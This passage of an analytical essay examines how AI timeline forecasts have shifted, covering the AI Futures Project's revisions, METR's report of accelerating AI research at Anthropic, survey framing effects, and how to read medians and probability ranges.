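The dates are for slightly different milestones. Lifland's first date is for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger version of an AC, and Kokotajlo's is for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. The November dates are for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which could also do a company's coding, so an AC should arrive no later than a SAR.

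The shift in 2025 came mostly from changes to the model rather than from events. With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a lower estimate of how much partly automated research helps. The old model left out diminishing returns and had a bug that overstated how much early AI helped. Updated estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for chips to run experiments each added about a year.

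New evidence mattered more in 2026. METR's revised tests showed faster growth, new models stayed on the faster trend, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo had written in December 2025 that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, because developers couldn't keep increasing reinforcement learning so quickly, but METR then reported an acceleration.

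Lifland's dates show how misleading it can be to grade a forecast before the event. In April 2025 his model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. At the end of 2025 he wrote that 2030 looked closer to the truth and that he was glad he had adjusted. Eleven months later he expected a SAR in 2027, which would make even the model's date too late.

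The speed-up that the forecasters inferred from METR's report, to which their August model had given less than a 4% chance, should reduce trust in the model. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure that the model was sound, and thinks an unsound model would have left a 30% chance of such a speed-up. The chance that the model is sound is now

0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 35%

METR's estimate could also be wrong. If the true speed-up is 1.3x, the low end of its range, and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.2x, within the range Ryan Greenblatt expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x six weeks before the report. Forecasters who took that estimate seriously had less reason to be surprised.

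This group has revised its forecasts by decades before. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI from about 2070 (in 2018) to 2027 (by the end of 2022), and Lifland moved his from 2060 (in 2021) to 2031 (in April 2025). In November 2023, Kokotajlo also gave 2027 as his median date for when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote.

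Forecasters should revise when they learn something, and revisions in both directions suggest that they aren't simply defending a date. But their medians have moved by several years at a time, and today's medians could do the same. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that modelling and intuition together work better than intuition alone. That is a reasonable case for using a model, but it doesn't make the resulting dates precise.

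### Who else was wrong

At the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
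| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30 billion |

These forecasters were mostly early in their careers and expected very capable AI soon, but they underestimated revenue by nearly half. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Accurate forecasts for one year therefore don't show whose date for replacing remote workers is right. Two people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how much those scores matter at work.

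Other groups expected much slower progress than has occurred. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, though formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July.

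Todd attributes some of his errors to his choice of trend. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued on the new trend.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress. In a 2022 tournament, they expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-range questions, so neither group is clearly more trustworthy.

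Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that tracks prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and rated only one correct, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The four incorrect predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, become smarter than any person by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate is a poor measure of forecasters' accuracy in general.

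Some incorrect forecasts were close. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open problems that includes Navier–Stokes, in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as false. Going by the Navier–Stokes result, his forecast was less than a year too early, while the median researcher's forecast in the 2024 survey was about 28 years too late. Similarly, Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

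Three of the website's four misses were about people's work, while the forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about test scores, mathematics and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment. The sample is small, but it suggests that forecasts have tended to underestimate how quickly AI's abilities would improve, while the boldest forecasts about jobs have tended to predict change too soon. A forecast of when AI could do remote work may therefore be a poor guide to when employers will use it for that work.

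### Two wordings, 69 years apart

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 and that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. These answers are hard to reconcile. Machines that did every task better than people could also do every job, so the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks.

The word "occupation" may make people think of customers, laws and particular workplaces, even though they were told in the question about tasks to consider feasibility and not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap between the answers to framing, and warns that surveys may also attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about their field. The wording of a question could therefore greatly change a forecast of when AI will replace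 remote workers.

The date for tasks also moved quickly. A year earlier it was 2060, according to AI Impacts, the research project behind the survey. Half the participants gave the years in which they expected the chance of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others were asked for the chance of success within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning such answers into a single date takes two further choices. Analysts must choose which curve to fit to each person's three answers and how to combine the curves. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40. A curve with the same chance of success every year reaches 50% after about 64 years. A lognormal curve, a common choice for skewed quantities, reaches it after about 73. Both fit the answers well, so the nine-year difference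 comes from the analyst's choice of curve.

The meaning of a forecast's percentage can be unclear. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario, but restored the original wording after critics objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share can differ from the probability; if every member were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario, the average answer would be 23%, but no member would think there was a 23% chance that most of the panel would choose it.

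### Shared evidence that outsiders can't check

METR's report on Anthropic changed many forecasts at once, even though parts of it were redacted. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes some of the unredacted reasoning. More staff, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the speed-up. Their analysis doesn't establish how much AI itself contributed, and outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the redacted data.

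METR also depends on Anthropic for access, so nobody else can repeat its analysis. Mother Jones reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on the company under this arrangement, and that METR's own Ajeya Cotra called for far more and better concrete evidence. This dependence doesn't show that METR's conclusion is wrong, especially as its team had expected less acceleration.

Agreement among forecasters adds little if they all rely on the same report. Suppose n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and any two of those errors have a correlation of ρ. Together they are worth

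n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. Five forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Kokotajlo also partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast AI's help to programmers is growing, so some of their agreement reflects conversation rather than separate evidence.

Time horizons are also hard to measure precisely when the best models pass nearly all the test tasks. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would practically give up measuring them by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much to build and to time. METR has since added longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for them are estimates. Without precise measurements, forecasters can't tell which curve AI is on until late. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and first doubles in 131 days, a year later it would be about 96 hours on the table's slowing curve, 111 on the steady one and 137 on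 the accelerating one. METR's confidence interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is far too wide to distinguish these curves.

The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its forecasts, so they are not directly comparable with forecasts of what will actually happen. The group puts the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown large enough to prevent this, the overall chance falls to 25% to 46%. The group said in August that it assumed no substantial slowdown because it found such forecasts more informative than guesses about how much governments or companies would intervene.

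### Reading a range from 2027 to 2070

In August 2026, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. Lifland didn't think an AC was more likely than not to arrive in or near 2030, though a headline would probably give only that median year.

His probability that an AC will exist rises from 10% to 50% in about two and a half years, or 15 points a year. It then takes nearly 41 years to reach 90%, or one point a year on average. The likeliest time is therefore probably before the median, and the late dates form a long, thin tail. If no AC exists by January 2030, his forecast implies a one-in-five chance that none will exist until after October 2070, more than 40 years later.

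Some news articles have misled readers by confusing a forecast's most likely year with its median. *AI 2027* described roughly what its authors thought most likely, but their medians were later. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that the group had moved its forecast for automated coding from 2027 to the 2030s. The AI Futures Project objected that such articles compared an old most likely year with a new date based on median inputs. The new date was also based on Lifland's inputs, but the articles presented it as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

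Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 90% chance of an AC by April 2030. If none exists by then, that will count heavily against his forecast, but much less against Lifland's, which gave that outcome nearly even odds. An AC in late 2027 would fit both forecasts, so it wouldn't show which one was better.

The chance that something will happen by a particular date is more useful for making a decision than the median forecast. A student who began a four-year programming degree in September 2026 will finish in mid-2030. Lifland's August forecast gives slightly more than a 50% chance that a leading AI company will value AI more than its human programmers by then, and Kokotajlo's gives more than 90%.
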